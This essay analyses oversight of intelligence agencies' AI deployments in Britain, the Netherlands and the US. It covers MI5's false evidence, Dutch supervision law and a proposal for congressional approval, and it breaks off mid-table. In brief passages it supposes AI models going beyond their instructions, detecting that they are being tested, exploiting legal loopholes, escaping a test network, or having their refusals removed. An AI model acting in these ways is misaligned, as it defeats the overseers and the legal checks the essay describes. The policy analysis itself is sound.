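For the operation stage, the panel asks whether this is an appropriate use of the model and whether the new data resembles the data the agency trained and tested it on. It also asks whether staff can halt the work partway and can understand and act on the results. Finally, it asks whether people can realistically inspect the output, since an analyst could not follow a rule to check every result if the model produced ten thousand a day.

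The panel's last stage, exploitation, covers what the agency does with the results. The panel asks who sees them, what training those people have, and whether one model's output goes directly into another model or back into its own training data without human intervention. It also wants a way to report harm. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a recent case that shows why. An application's unusual behaviour made GCHQ's method of finding new suspects unreliable, and on five occasions officers stopped and detained people at ports and airports because of the errors. IPCO judged that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, and Martin doesn't report that AI was involved. An AI model that made the same kind of mistake could affect a much larger group before anyone noticed.

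The panel wrote these questions for systems that sort or predict from personal data. They are good questions for that purpose but much less useful for a hacking model. The panel does ask whether a human decides before one tool triggers another, which would have exposed the automated "use your best judgement" replies in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. But it doesn't ask what happens if a model goes beyond its instructions, whether a less dangerous model would be enough, or how the agency would stop someone from stealing the weights.

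The last of these may be the most urgent. In its annual report for 2025, published in October 2026, IPCO disclosed that GCHQ could not account for portable storage devices that the agency itself numbered "in the thousands". Some may hold data collected under the 2016 Act. IPCO did not allege that an adversary has any of them, and GCHQ described the problem as poor record-keeping, which it says it has fixed. The weights of many models fit on a portable drive, so a commissioner should want evidence that the agency can account for its drives before approving its possession of a model's weights.

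### MI5's false evidence

In the case of Agent X, IPCO and two courts relied on a false account from MI5. X was an MI5 agent and a violent right-wing extremist who had assaulted his girlfriend. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny that someone is its agent, but an officer departed from that policy while talking to Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist who was investigating X. When MI5 later went to court to stop the BBC from naming X, it said falsely that it had kept to the policy. It repeated this account before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and in a judicial review.

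On 2 July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal, the commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing the interests of people excluded from secret hearings. It also found serious procedural deficiencies in the investigations that followed and called for an independent investigation. The tribunal agreed on 30 July and added its own questions. Starmer, as prime minister, then directed the commissioner to investigate (Starmer, 2025, *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*).

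Leveson's deputy, John Goldring, led the investigation. IPCO's *Publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings, which the office released on 16 July 2026:

- The officer who had departed from the policy knew what he had done and did not report it. Others in MI5 also knew, but they let the false account persist.
- The file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry.
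- MI5 wrongly assured IPCO that it had kept to the policy, and later did so again, relying on answers it had already given in the litigation.
- Officers failed in their duty of candour. MI5's lawyers assumed that everyone contributing to its corporate witness statements understood that duty, and never explained it to them.

According to the BBC, the false assurances also led IPCO to rewrite a critical report about MI5 in a more positive light, and IPCO said it had been misled into amending its draft. After Goldring's investigation, Leveson said that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability."

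MI5 apologised in 2025, and its director general has set up a major change programme, which IPCO will monitor. Leveson acknowledged that MI5 had already changed how it handled agents after a critical IPCO inspection in 2022, and that later inspections had tested those changes. The government remains confident in the system as a whole. In December 2025, after both judgments but before Goldring's report, Starmer (2025) told Parliament that Britain's oversight was among the strongest and most effective in the world.

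The false account concerned a court case and an inspection, so none of this shows that a commissioner approved a warrant on false evidence. MI5's earlier failures in handling data are a closer example. Computer Weekly reports that MI5 knew of problems in its systems by 2015 and 2016 but did not tell the home secretary or its overseers. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data, and that home secretaries had kept signing warrants despite clear indications of unlawful conduct. A minister who approves surveillance relies on the agency to store and delete the results lawfully. Anyone who approved an AI project on the condition that MI5 delete its training data after six months would rely on MI5 in the same way.

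The American judges in the Carter Page case had no way to notice what the FBI left out. IPCO was better placed because it could question MI5 directly and had legal powers to obtain records, but when it asked again, it mostly got the same wrong answer. De Simone could contradict MI5 because he had been the other party to the conversation. In an AI review, the supplier or an outside tester could provide a similar check on the agency by sending its results straight to the reviewer. The officials who ran the agency's own tests should also sign for them personally, since a corporate statement let MI5's officers contribute to evidence without understanding their duties to the court.

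Access to original records also matters, and agencies don't always grant it. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. An AI model could be in use throughout a similar delay. A statute could prevent this by barring approval until the reviewer has every document it requested.

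Checking records also takes much longer than reading a summary, and IPCO is short of money. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had a combined £4.5 billion in 2024/25. IPCO has already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work, and has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

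## The Netherlands: from prior approval to continuous supervision

In Britain, IPCO both approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. The Netherlands divides these jobs between two bodies. The TIB, a three-member committee, must approve certain intrusive powers before the civilian and military intelligence services (the AIVD and MIVD) can use them. The CTIVD supervises the services during and after their operations. Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some decisions from the TIB to the CTIVD, so the country is testing how far supervision during an operation can replace prior approval.

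### A committee with a technical member

The responsible minister decides on a request first. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, and the service normally can't start until the committee finds the approval lawful. Two of the three members have long experience in the judiciary and the third is a technical expert, according to the TIB. In Britain the technical panel only advises the commissioner, whereas the Dutch expert helps decide every case. The committee applies five tests:

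- **Necessity:** the service needs the power for its task.
- **Proportionality:** the harm is not excessive compared with the aim.
- **Subsidiarity:** no less intrusive power would achieve the aim.
- **Targeting:** the service uses the power as narrowly as possible.
- **Form:** the request contains everything required by the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017.

Approval usually lasts three months, and each renewal goes back to both the minister and the TIB. The service must then report what the previous period produced.

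| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 4,445 | 4,615 |
| Found unlawful | 159 | 206 |
| Share found unlawful | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Share using the urgent procedure | 4.8% | 2.9% |

The number of refusals for 2024 comes from Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. The TIB (2025) reported that the total that year was more than 30% higher than in 2023. Even so, the committee decides about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval.

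In 2025 the services revised almost 70% of the refused requests and got them approved. That left 60, about one a week, that the services did not resubmit or that the TIB refused more than once. Many refusals concerned people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did. The TIB sometimes approves such requests, but not on the scale the services wanted. It also considered more than a quarter of its refusals to the AIVD, and about 15% of those to the MIVD, avoidable because they resulted from carelessness, such as missing information.

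One refusal shows the value of an expert reviewer. The MIVD asked to hack a target but did not describe the technical risks. The TIB knew of risks from its own work, so it ruled that neither it nor the minister could judge whether the hack would be proportionate.

### What the services wanted

An approval tied to particular computers can quickly become outdated. If a hacking group moves to a new server overnight, a service that has to seek new approval may lose track of it. Before the temporary law, both services argued that the 2017 Act held them back and that they needed more speed and flexibility, especially in cyber operations.

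In *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, the interior and defence ministers, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), describe growing digital threats, mainly from Russia and China. They want supervision to suit the stage and pace of an operation. A supervisor who follows an operation as it develops can also see things nobody could have included in the original request.

Parliament accepted much of this argument. The law, *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024), took effect on 1 July 2024 and expires after four years. Most of it covers only investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests, but its rules on bulk datasets apply more widely.

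| Activity | Decision beforehand | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring computer systems | The head of the service approves, without the TIB | The service notifies the CTIVD, which can stop it |
| Hacking or tapping a target | The minister and TIB still approve | The service can follow the same target to a new device or number, but must notify the CTIVD |
| Automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception | The minister approves, without the TIB | The CTIVD can stop it |
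| Keeping a bulk dataset beyond 18 months | The minister can extend the limit by up to a year at a time | The CTIVD can intervene, and must consider doing so at the third extension in a row |
| Collecting a phone user's traffic and location data in real time | The TIB must now approve | The ordinary rules apply |

Metadata is roughly what British law calls communications data. The last row adds prior approval, which the government introduced because of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

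### How the CTIVD can stop an operation

The CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. Without binding powers, however, it cannot end a practice it finds unlawful. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes a dispute over the services' cybersecurity partnerships with companies. The CTIVD had said since December 2023 that some of these partnerships had no adequate legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and two years later the services were still drafting policy rules for the partnerships.

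The temporary law gives the CTIVD binding powers over the activities it took over from the TIB:

1. The CTIVD sends the minister a provisional ruling that an activity is unlawful. It can propose ending the activity, destroying the data, or both.
2. The minister has three days to respond.
3. The CTIVD issues its final ruling. The minister must carry it out within three days and inform parliament of the ruling.
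4. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, within two weeks. The appeal doesn't suspend the ruling, but a request for urgent relief does until a judge decides on it.

The minister can also appeal against the TIB's refusals under the temporary law. The court hears these cases in private and can add a technical expert to the panel. It publishes its judgments without the secret parts. The law provides no appeal against an approval, so a mistake in the government's favour is much less likely to reach the court.

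By the end of 2025 there had been one appeal. The defence minister won it in May 2025 because the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the minister's approval and how the service would reduce the data it collected. The court told the TIB to decide again. That result supports allowing appeals, since even a reviewer with technical expertise can get the facts wrong.

As of December 2025, the CTIVD had never used its power to stop an operation. In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) said milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could issue a binding order. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows how well the power works when a minister resists.

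### What the first evaluations found

The temporary law took effect before its supervisor was ready. The CTIVD was short of office space and staff, and full binding supervision started only on 1 October 2025, 15 months late. In the meantime, the services made little or no use of several of the new powers, partly because the TIB would review requests only if the CTIVD could supervise the operations. An AI law could formally require that a supervisor be able to exercise oversight before an agency gains a new freedom.

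Ministers Rijkaart and Brekelmans report that the law has given the services a better view of hostile states, and that following targets without a new request has made operations more effective. These findings come from interviews inside the two services. The option to add devices or numbers had been tested in only three pilot requests, and the ministers say it is too early for a complete picture.

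They also complain that the TIB took more than four weeks over a few requests, and favour a legal deadline. The committee accepts that some decisions were slow, but says it must write much longer rulings because of the new appeal. In one case, a law meant to make the services faster nearly interrupted an operation that had run for years under the ordinary law. The committee expected to refuse the renewal, so it suggested applying under the 2017 Act instead, and then approved that request immediately.

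Critics first question the temporary law's results. In its letter, the TIB (2025) said that hacking operations under the law had not produced the significant extra intelligence the services had promised. It also remains concerned that bulk interception of internet cables yields too little to justify the intrusion. A small number of renewals is weak evidence of failure, but no weaker than the ministers' evidence of success. In the lower house, members of GroenLinks-PvdA regretted that the evaluation was not a full one (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

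The critics also fear that the temporary exceptions will become permanent. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026) points out that the temporary law is the blueprint for the permanent one, even though the temporary law drops a TIB check on automated analysis and loosens limits on keeping bulk data.

This has already happened with one safeguard. After a referendum on the 2017 Act, the government promised to filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services, such as Netflix and Spotify, before analysts could examine it. The temporary law ended that promise for investigations of hostile states. The intelligence services then found it impractical to run two collection systems, so the ministers proposed dropping the early filter for everyone. They argued that hostile actors also use streaming and download services, and agreed to wait for a debate in parliament.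 An agency with one model for domestic work and another with fewer safeguards for foreign work would face the same pressure to keep only the second.

The services have a better argument than their critics about following a known target to a new device, because the TIB has already considered the person and the purpose. The critics are more persuasive on bulk data, because a new method of analysis or another year of storage can affect people whom no reviewer has considered individually.

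### One body for both jobs

The coalition agreement of January 2026 promises to speed up a new intelligence act, which the TIB expects in summer 2028. The plan is to merge the TIB and CTIVD into a single college for prior approval, supervision and complaints, which both bodies support. They already have to consult each other on operations under the temporary law, and a merged body could use what it learns during an operation when the service asks to renew it.

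Merging approval and supervision creates a risk of bias, because a body may not want to admit that it should have refused an operation it approved. Both supervisors acknowledge this risk and say that some foreign overseers have organised themselves to avoid it. Separate staff for the two tasks would help. This matters even more for AI, where an inspector may have to tell colleagues that they misjudged the tests of a model they approved.

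### What the supervisors have said about AI

In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of how the services use AI and automated data analysis. It planned to survey the systems and estimate the risks to citizens' rights, then decide whether to investigate the systems' legality. This is a sensible first step, but it means the CTIVD did not yet have an overview of the tools.

By the end of 2025, the services had also not used the temporary law's rule on automated analysis of bulk metadata. They disagreed with both supervisors about how far the underlying power extends, and agreed to wait. Parliament had already removed the need for the TIB's approval, so this restraint depended on the services' cooperation. The Rathenau Instituut adds that the 2017 Act has no stronger safeguards for more powerful analysis techniques or more intimate kinds of data.

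The CTIVD announced an in-depth investigation of bulk datasets in September 2024 and delivered its report in June 2026, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026). The headline of The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Dutch Intelligence Got Caught Feeding Citizen Data Into Its Own AI* is weak evidence for the serious accusation it makes about the findings. Many of the findings concern poor management of the datasets and weak control over who could see them. The services are now building software that ties data access to the approval period.

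The investigation took more than 20 months, and a supplier could replace a model several times in that period. Continuous supervision of AI would need a much faster process for reviewing updates, alongside in-depth investigations.

### Supervising a model that changes every month

Suppose the AIVD uses a model to find foreign hackers' servers, and the supplier updates it every month. If the TIB had to approve each version and took four weeks, the next update would arrive just as the review ended. The Dutch rule on following a target offers a better approach. An update could go ahead under supervision if the purpose, users, data and powers stay the same, and if repeated tests show no dangerous new capability or weaker safeguard. That would cover most bug fixes and a move to faster hardware.

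The agency would need a new decision if an update changed something the reviewer had weighed, for example if the model started reading messages of people in the Netherlands or became able to break into the servers it finds.

A service should get approval before fine-tuning a model on new personal data or giving another agency a copy of the weights, even when the purpose stays the same, because an order to stop would come too late. The CTIVD can order a service to destroy data, but deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The service might have to go back to an older version of the model and repeat the training.

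The CTIVD would also need more information than it gets under the temporary law. When a service head approves the exploration of a computer system, the notice to the CTIVD contains only a reference number and a date. A notice about a model update should include a list of changes and the full test results, including failures, because although the CTIVD could look these up in the services' systems, it would first need a reason to do so.

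The three-day deadlines are also too long for AI. Unlawful activity could continue for about six days after a provisional ruling, or longer if the minister requests urgent relief. A hacking agent could attack thousands of systems in that time. An AI law should let the supervisor pause a model immediately and hear the minister afterwards, with a quick appeal in case the pause was a mistake.

Twelve small updates in a year, each harmless on its own, might also add up to a model that the reviewer would never have approved. One solution is to require a full review after a fixed number of updates, much as the Dutch rule requires the CTIVD to look at the third extension of a bulk dataset. That review should compare the model with the version originally approved, because comparing it only with last month's version could miss most of the change.

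## A proposal for approval by Congress

Britain and the Netherlands leave individual surveillance decisions to ministers, commissioners and committees, under rules their parliaments have written. Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, wants the US Congress to decide some AI cases itself. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he proposes requiring a new law for each AI system the executive deploys in the work it could most easily abuse.

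### From a general ban to a specific permission

The process would have six steps:

1. Congress names "Protected Use Cases", areas where AI could threaten the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact are weak. Candidates include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment.
2. A statute bans AI in those areas unless another statute explicitly allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act works in a similar way, by keeping regular troops out of domestic law enforcement without express authorisation.
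3. The statute exempts low-risk classes of system, and also testing and development.
4. An agency builds and tests a prototype with generous funding from Congress. It briefs the relevant committees and asks which tests they want.
5. The president submits a report on one specific deployment.
6. Congress negotiates, adds conditions and votes on an ordinary bill. If the bill becomes law, that deployment can go ahead, but the ban still applies to every other system.

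The submission would describe the models, their safeguards, and the test results. It would also specify who may use the system and for what, how overseers can inspect it, and which changes the agency may make without another vote. Congress could allow security fixes and interface improvements, for example, but forbid riskier uses. It could also set an expiry date, approve only a small deployment at first, or make the whole approval void if the agency breaks any safeguard.

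The ban depends on what an agency does with a model, not on how powerful the model is. The table applies O'Keefe's candidate list to some possible requests.

| Request | Would Congress have to vote? |
|---|---|
| The FBI wants a general-purpose model to search stored intelligence for spies inside the country | Yes |
| The Pentagon wants AI to direct troops deployed in an American city | Yes |
| The NSA wants a hacking model with its filters off, to use against a foreign army | No, unless Congress adds foreign operations to the list |
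| The FBI wants to fine-tune a model on old case files to see whether it works | Probably not, because this is development |
| A city police force wants to predict who will protest | No, because the ban covers only the federal executive |

The exemption for low-risk systems could also be too broad. O'Keefe suggests exempting "narrow" AI, usually meaning systems built for one kind of task, because such systems seem unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. But a tool that only ranks people by how likely they are to join a protest is narrow, and a government could use it for repression without replacing anybody. A drafter should base the exemption on what a tool does to people, and keep any tool that picks out individuals under the ban.

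Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. The threat to suppliers is probably more useful, because the Justice Department answers to the president. An official who acts on the president's orders has little reason to fear prosecution before the next administration, and might get a pardon first. A supplier's lawyers would want to check the statute before the company delivered anything, but this safeguard would not apply if the agency downloaded an open model without involving a supplier.

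### The premises

O'Keefe's argument starts, like Forethought's, from people's ability to refuse unlawful orders. He then reasons as follows:

1. AI could eventually do the work of whole departments, and could be built to obey without question.
2. The design of those systems would then matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate has to confirm.
3. Congress cannot write rules in advance that settle every design choice.
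4. A specific system is easier to judge than a general rule is to write.
5. Congress should therefore approve specific systems before the executive uses them in its most dangerous work.

The claim about whole departments is a forecast. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter concede that AI has not yet transformed how the executive works. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, expects the change sooner than most. He told the newsletter Executive Functions that the AI of the next three to five years could massively increase a president's control over the executive branch. But the argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because a dozen loyal officials with a system that searches records and drafts warrants could do a lot of harm while the rest of the department carried on as before. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI systems won't by default leak to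 the press, as the people who exposed past scandals did. However, software can log every instruction it gets, which human conspirators rarely do.

The comparison with a department head is only partly right. Buying AI does move policy into procurement contracts without public input, as Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* But the same model could produce very different lists of suspects under two attorneys general. Congress therefore needs to examine both the model, whose design determines which abuses are possible, and the person in charge, who decides whether to attempt them.

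O'Keefe also wants Congress to assess a system's "character" much as senators assess a nominee's. Senators can examine decades of a nominee's conduct, but Congress would have only a few months of test results for a new model, which may have detected that it was being tested. But testers can put a model through ten thousand invented situations, far more than a nominee could be asked to face.

The premise about rules is the most convincing. O'Keefe previously argued that government AI should be designed to follow the law. He now points out that a clever system could find loopholes, and using a loophole is legal by definition. However, this supports prior review in general rather than review by Congress specifically, because a court or commissioner could also decide questions the rules leave open.

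Judging a specific system is easier for a trained evaluator with complete test records. Most members of Congress are not evaluators, and in 1995 Congress defunded its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised them on new technology for more than two decades. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups providing that advice instead. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told a House subcommittee in March that staff say in every session that they feel behind.

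### A research office for Congress

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, to supply the missing expertise. Its staff would analyse each submission, run some of their own tests and check the scientific quality of tests by the executive and outside organisations. Some staff would hold security clearances and work on secure computers, and members of Congress could come in to try a prototype. He doesn't want Congress to depend on CAISI, the government's testing centre, because it belongs to the executive.

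CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staff, plus a shared nonpartisan group. The majority would get more money, with significant protections for the minority. This would give each party advice it trusts, but it could also leave Congress with two conflicting accounts of whether a model escaped its test network. It would be better for the shared staff to run the tests and for the party staff to debate how Congress should respond to the results.

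Other proposals would help Congress with technology more broadly. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. Wilson wants an office to help the House keep up with technology and use it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), the Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to support the research service that briefs members. An office able to test frontier models on classified computers would surely cost far more.

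### A system that looks for crimes

O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines information the government already has or can lawfully get, including purchased data, intelligence, public camera footage, material from the open internet and mortgage applications. The system identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. He thinks it would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed.

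Suppose a government AI system finds 40,000 people who said on a mortgage application that they would live in a house and then rented it out, but prosecutors have time for only 200 cases. If an official tells the system to start with donors to the other party, all 200 defendants could be guilty and every warrant could be sound. A judge who sees one warrant at a time would notice nothing wrong. A defendant could claim selective prosecution, but that defence is hard to win, and the proof would be inside the government's system.

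Under the proposal, Congress would see the whole system before its first search and could set conditions such as these:

| Part of the submission | Possible condition |
|---|---|
| Data | The law lists every source, and adding one needs another vote |
| Order of cases | The system ranks cases by the size of the loss, or picks them at random |
| Testing | The system must treat invented people alike if they differ only in their politics |
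| Users | Only a named unit of career prosecutors can enter instructions |
| Records | The system logs every instruction and every case that prosecutors drop |
| Duration | Permission ends after one year |

The test on invented people matters because a model can infer someone's politics from an address or a magazine subscription, even if party membership is removed from the data. A law that only banned political targeting wouldn't make it easier to detect.

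Congress might also decide that no conditions would make a system acceptable. Many adults have probably made a false statement on some official form, and a government that can find an offence by nearly everyone can choose whom to punish. A commissioner who found the system lawful and well controlled would struggle to refuse it for that reason, but Congress can refuse simply because it doesn't want the government to have that much power. This is the best reason to involve Congress, though it applies to very few systems.

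### Gridlock and party loyalty

Approval would be harder to get than the comparison with Senate confirmation suggests. A nominee needs a simple majority in one chamber, while a bill needs to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry but thinks transforming the executive branch with AI without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major defence purchases.

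That history shows that Congress can handle detail, but not that it can work quickly. Many requests would probably end up in the annual defence bill, one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. An agency that missed it might wait twelve months, by which time its supplier could have replaced the model. The request would also be one clause among hundreds, and few members would reject the whole bill to stop it.

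Approving a specific system could also make it harder for the government to change suppliers. An article in Lawfare argued in February that a future administration should be able to stop using xAI's Grok, which it called biased and misleading. Under O'Keefe's scheme, a president could drop an approved model immediately but would need another law to replace it with a competitor's. Congress could avoid this by approving in advance any replacement that passes the same tests.

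When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its members in Congress may approve whatever the president wants. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves describe Congress as driven by partisanship rather than by defence of its own powers. The Senate's 60-vote rule would usually give the minority party a say, although a determined majority can change that rule. A special procedure with a guaranteed vote and no filibuster would reduce gridlock, but it would remove the minority's main protection.

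Divided government has the opposite problem, because Congress might refuse a useful system if it distrusts the president who would control it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will face a Republican president from January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any distrust on their part could be well founded, since the safety of even a well-designed system depends partly on who gives it instructions.

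Party loyalty doesn't always decide what members of Congress do. In June the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of a Democratic bill on military AI, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, also sees both chambers' defence bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. But those members were setting rules for a department, and it would be harder for them to vote down a project that their own president had personally submitted.

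### Why approval has to be a full law

Letting one committee or one chamber decide would be much faster, but the Supreme Court ruled that out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration law had allowed either chamber to cancel the attorney general's decision to let a deportable person stay. The House of Representatives used this power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that the cancellation was a legislative act because it changed people's legal rights and duties, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto.

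O'Keefe's scheme complies with the ruling because Congress would give permission through ordinary legislation. The ruling also makes the default ban important. Under the ban, no deployment could begin until Congress approved it. If a deployment could instead begin after 60 days unless Congress objected, the objection would also need to be a law. The president could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

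After approval, the same rule works against Congress because a president could veto a bill that withdrew permission. Congress should therefore put a short expiry date in the original law. If the law also voids the approval after a breach, a court could decide whether the agency had broken a safeguard, but Congress could not leave that decision to one of its committees.

The ban itself would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote. A president who wants these tools has a reason to refuse to sign, so supporters might have to attach the ban to a bill that the president needs. A later Congress could also repeal the ban, or add one sentence permitting every use by the FBI. O'Keefe acknowledges that a statute can't bind Congress to approve only narrow, well-specified deployments.

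### Secret submissions and military authority

CAIRO's cleared staff could read a classified submission, and Congress already uses classified annexes to authorise secret intelligence spending. The greater difficulty is democratic accountability, because members who have to read the details in a secure room may just rely on the committee's advice, and voters can't judge a decision they can't see. Congress could publish the agency, purpose, types of data and expiry date, and keep the technical details and test tasks in the annex. It should reject any submission for a system used on Americans in the United States if the system's purpose has to stay secret.

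A president might also claim that Congress can't deny the commander-in-chief a military tool. But the Constitution gives Congress power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. The military claim is also weakest for domestic uses, and most of O'Keefe's candidate uses are domestic. If Congress added cyber operations abroad to the list, the president would have a much stronger case, particularly during an attack.

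O'Keefe describes no emergency route. The surveillance court's seven-day limit wouldn't work here, because Congress can rarely pass a law in a week. A statute could allow emergency use for 30 days, with immediate notice to Congress and a vote required for any second period. Without an emergency route, a president facing a real emergency would probably break the law and defend the decision later.

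### What an agency could do before the vote

The executive can't describe a specific system until someone has built and tested it, so O'Keefe would let agencies do that without permission. He recognises that an agency could use this exemption to get around the ban. He calls defining the exemption "a manageable legislative drafting task", but it may be the hardest clause in the statute to write.

The FBI could acquire a powerful model's weights, have its refusals removed and fine-tune it on years of real case files. It could then run the modified model on current records to measure its accuracy. Each of these steps is arguably development or testing. Congress would then be voting on whether the FBI may deploy a tool it already has. If Congress refused, the FBI would still have the weights, and its staff would have seen the names the test produced.

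The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 has a similar gap. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation that the Pentagon has not deployed operationally. They warn that these exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the department's AI work. For example, a powerful hacking model might have only 20 users and so be excluded from the assessment.

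Another section of the act contains more helpful language. It defines an AI "sandbox" as a secure, isolated computing environment where staff can experiment without affecting operational systems. A drafter could start there and exempt testing only under these conditions:

- The system runs in isolation, with no connection to the internet or to operational systems.
- The test data is invented, or comes from closed cases with identifying details removed.
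- Nobody uses the results in an investigation or operation.
- The supplier keeps the weights.
- The agency deletes any tuned version if Congress hasn't approved its deployment within a year.

These limits would be too strict for some legitimate work, since a model that does well on invented records may fail on real ones. An agency should therefore be able to ask an independent reviewer for permission to fine-tune on real personal data, remove safeguards or hold the weights. After *Chadha*, Congress can't give that decision to a committee or to CAIRO, though it can require the agency to notify both.

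*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a design that could fill this gap. It is meant for a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as training new models or giving systems wider permissions. A similar board could approve risky fine-tuning and leave the deployment decision to Congress. That would copy the two-stage approval in the Pentagon's weapons directive, but with reviewers from outside the department.

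### The bills before Congress

Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to O'Keefe. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled. Their research questions include whether Congress should have to approve individual systems and how it could make informed judgements about their safety.

No 2026 bill appears to require such a vote. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three proposals by senators. The House and Senate defence bills for fiscal year 2027 also cover military AI.

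| Measure | Main requirement | Who approves or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Puts the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and adds testing criteria | Pentagon officials |
| House defence bill | Makes the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems | Pentagon officials |
| Adam Schiff's HALO Act | Formal review before the Pentagon develops or fields a weapon, and again after major AI changes | Pentagon officials |
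| Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Approval for certain "high-consequence actions" | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Human authorisation for lethal strikes by autonomous systems | A human in the chain of command |

The Senate text would still be an advance, because a president can't rescind a statute by memorandum. It would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang points to two weaknesses. The office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. O'Keefe wants a vote on domestic surveillance more than on any other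 issue.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It calls for guidelines on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft also included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

Current law keeps Congress informed but does not give it a vote. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and to explain why. Basumallik and colleagues want further notice when a waiver runs longer than planned. The act also requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI systems, according to Lawfare.

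The House had passed its 2027 defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final version in late November. If they don't finish before January, the new Democratic majorities will take over the negotiations.

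## Audit by parliaments and inspectors after approval

After Congress, a judge or a commissioner has approved an AI system, auditors can find uses that went beyond the approved terms, check statements in the request file against the original records, and discover harms that nobody foresaw.

Inspectors can also find activities that no reviewer was told about. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), hosted a foreign agency's spy system for several years without telling its minister, the NZ Herald reported. The minister therefore had no chance to refuse. The GCSB didn't know whether the system was contributing to military strikes overseas. Brendan Horsley, the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, found failures in due diligence, record-keeping and staff training. He also said the system's use may have broken New Zealand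 law because it wasn't properly monitored, according to the Otago Daily Times. But his report came years after the hosting began, too late to prevent any strike the system had helped with.

### What each kind of auditor can see

An auditor may be a parliamentary committee, an inspector or a national audit office. The table compares one of each.

| | Committee: the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | Inspector: New Zealand's Inspector-General | Audit office: New Zealand's Auditor-General |
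|---|---|---|---|
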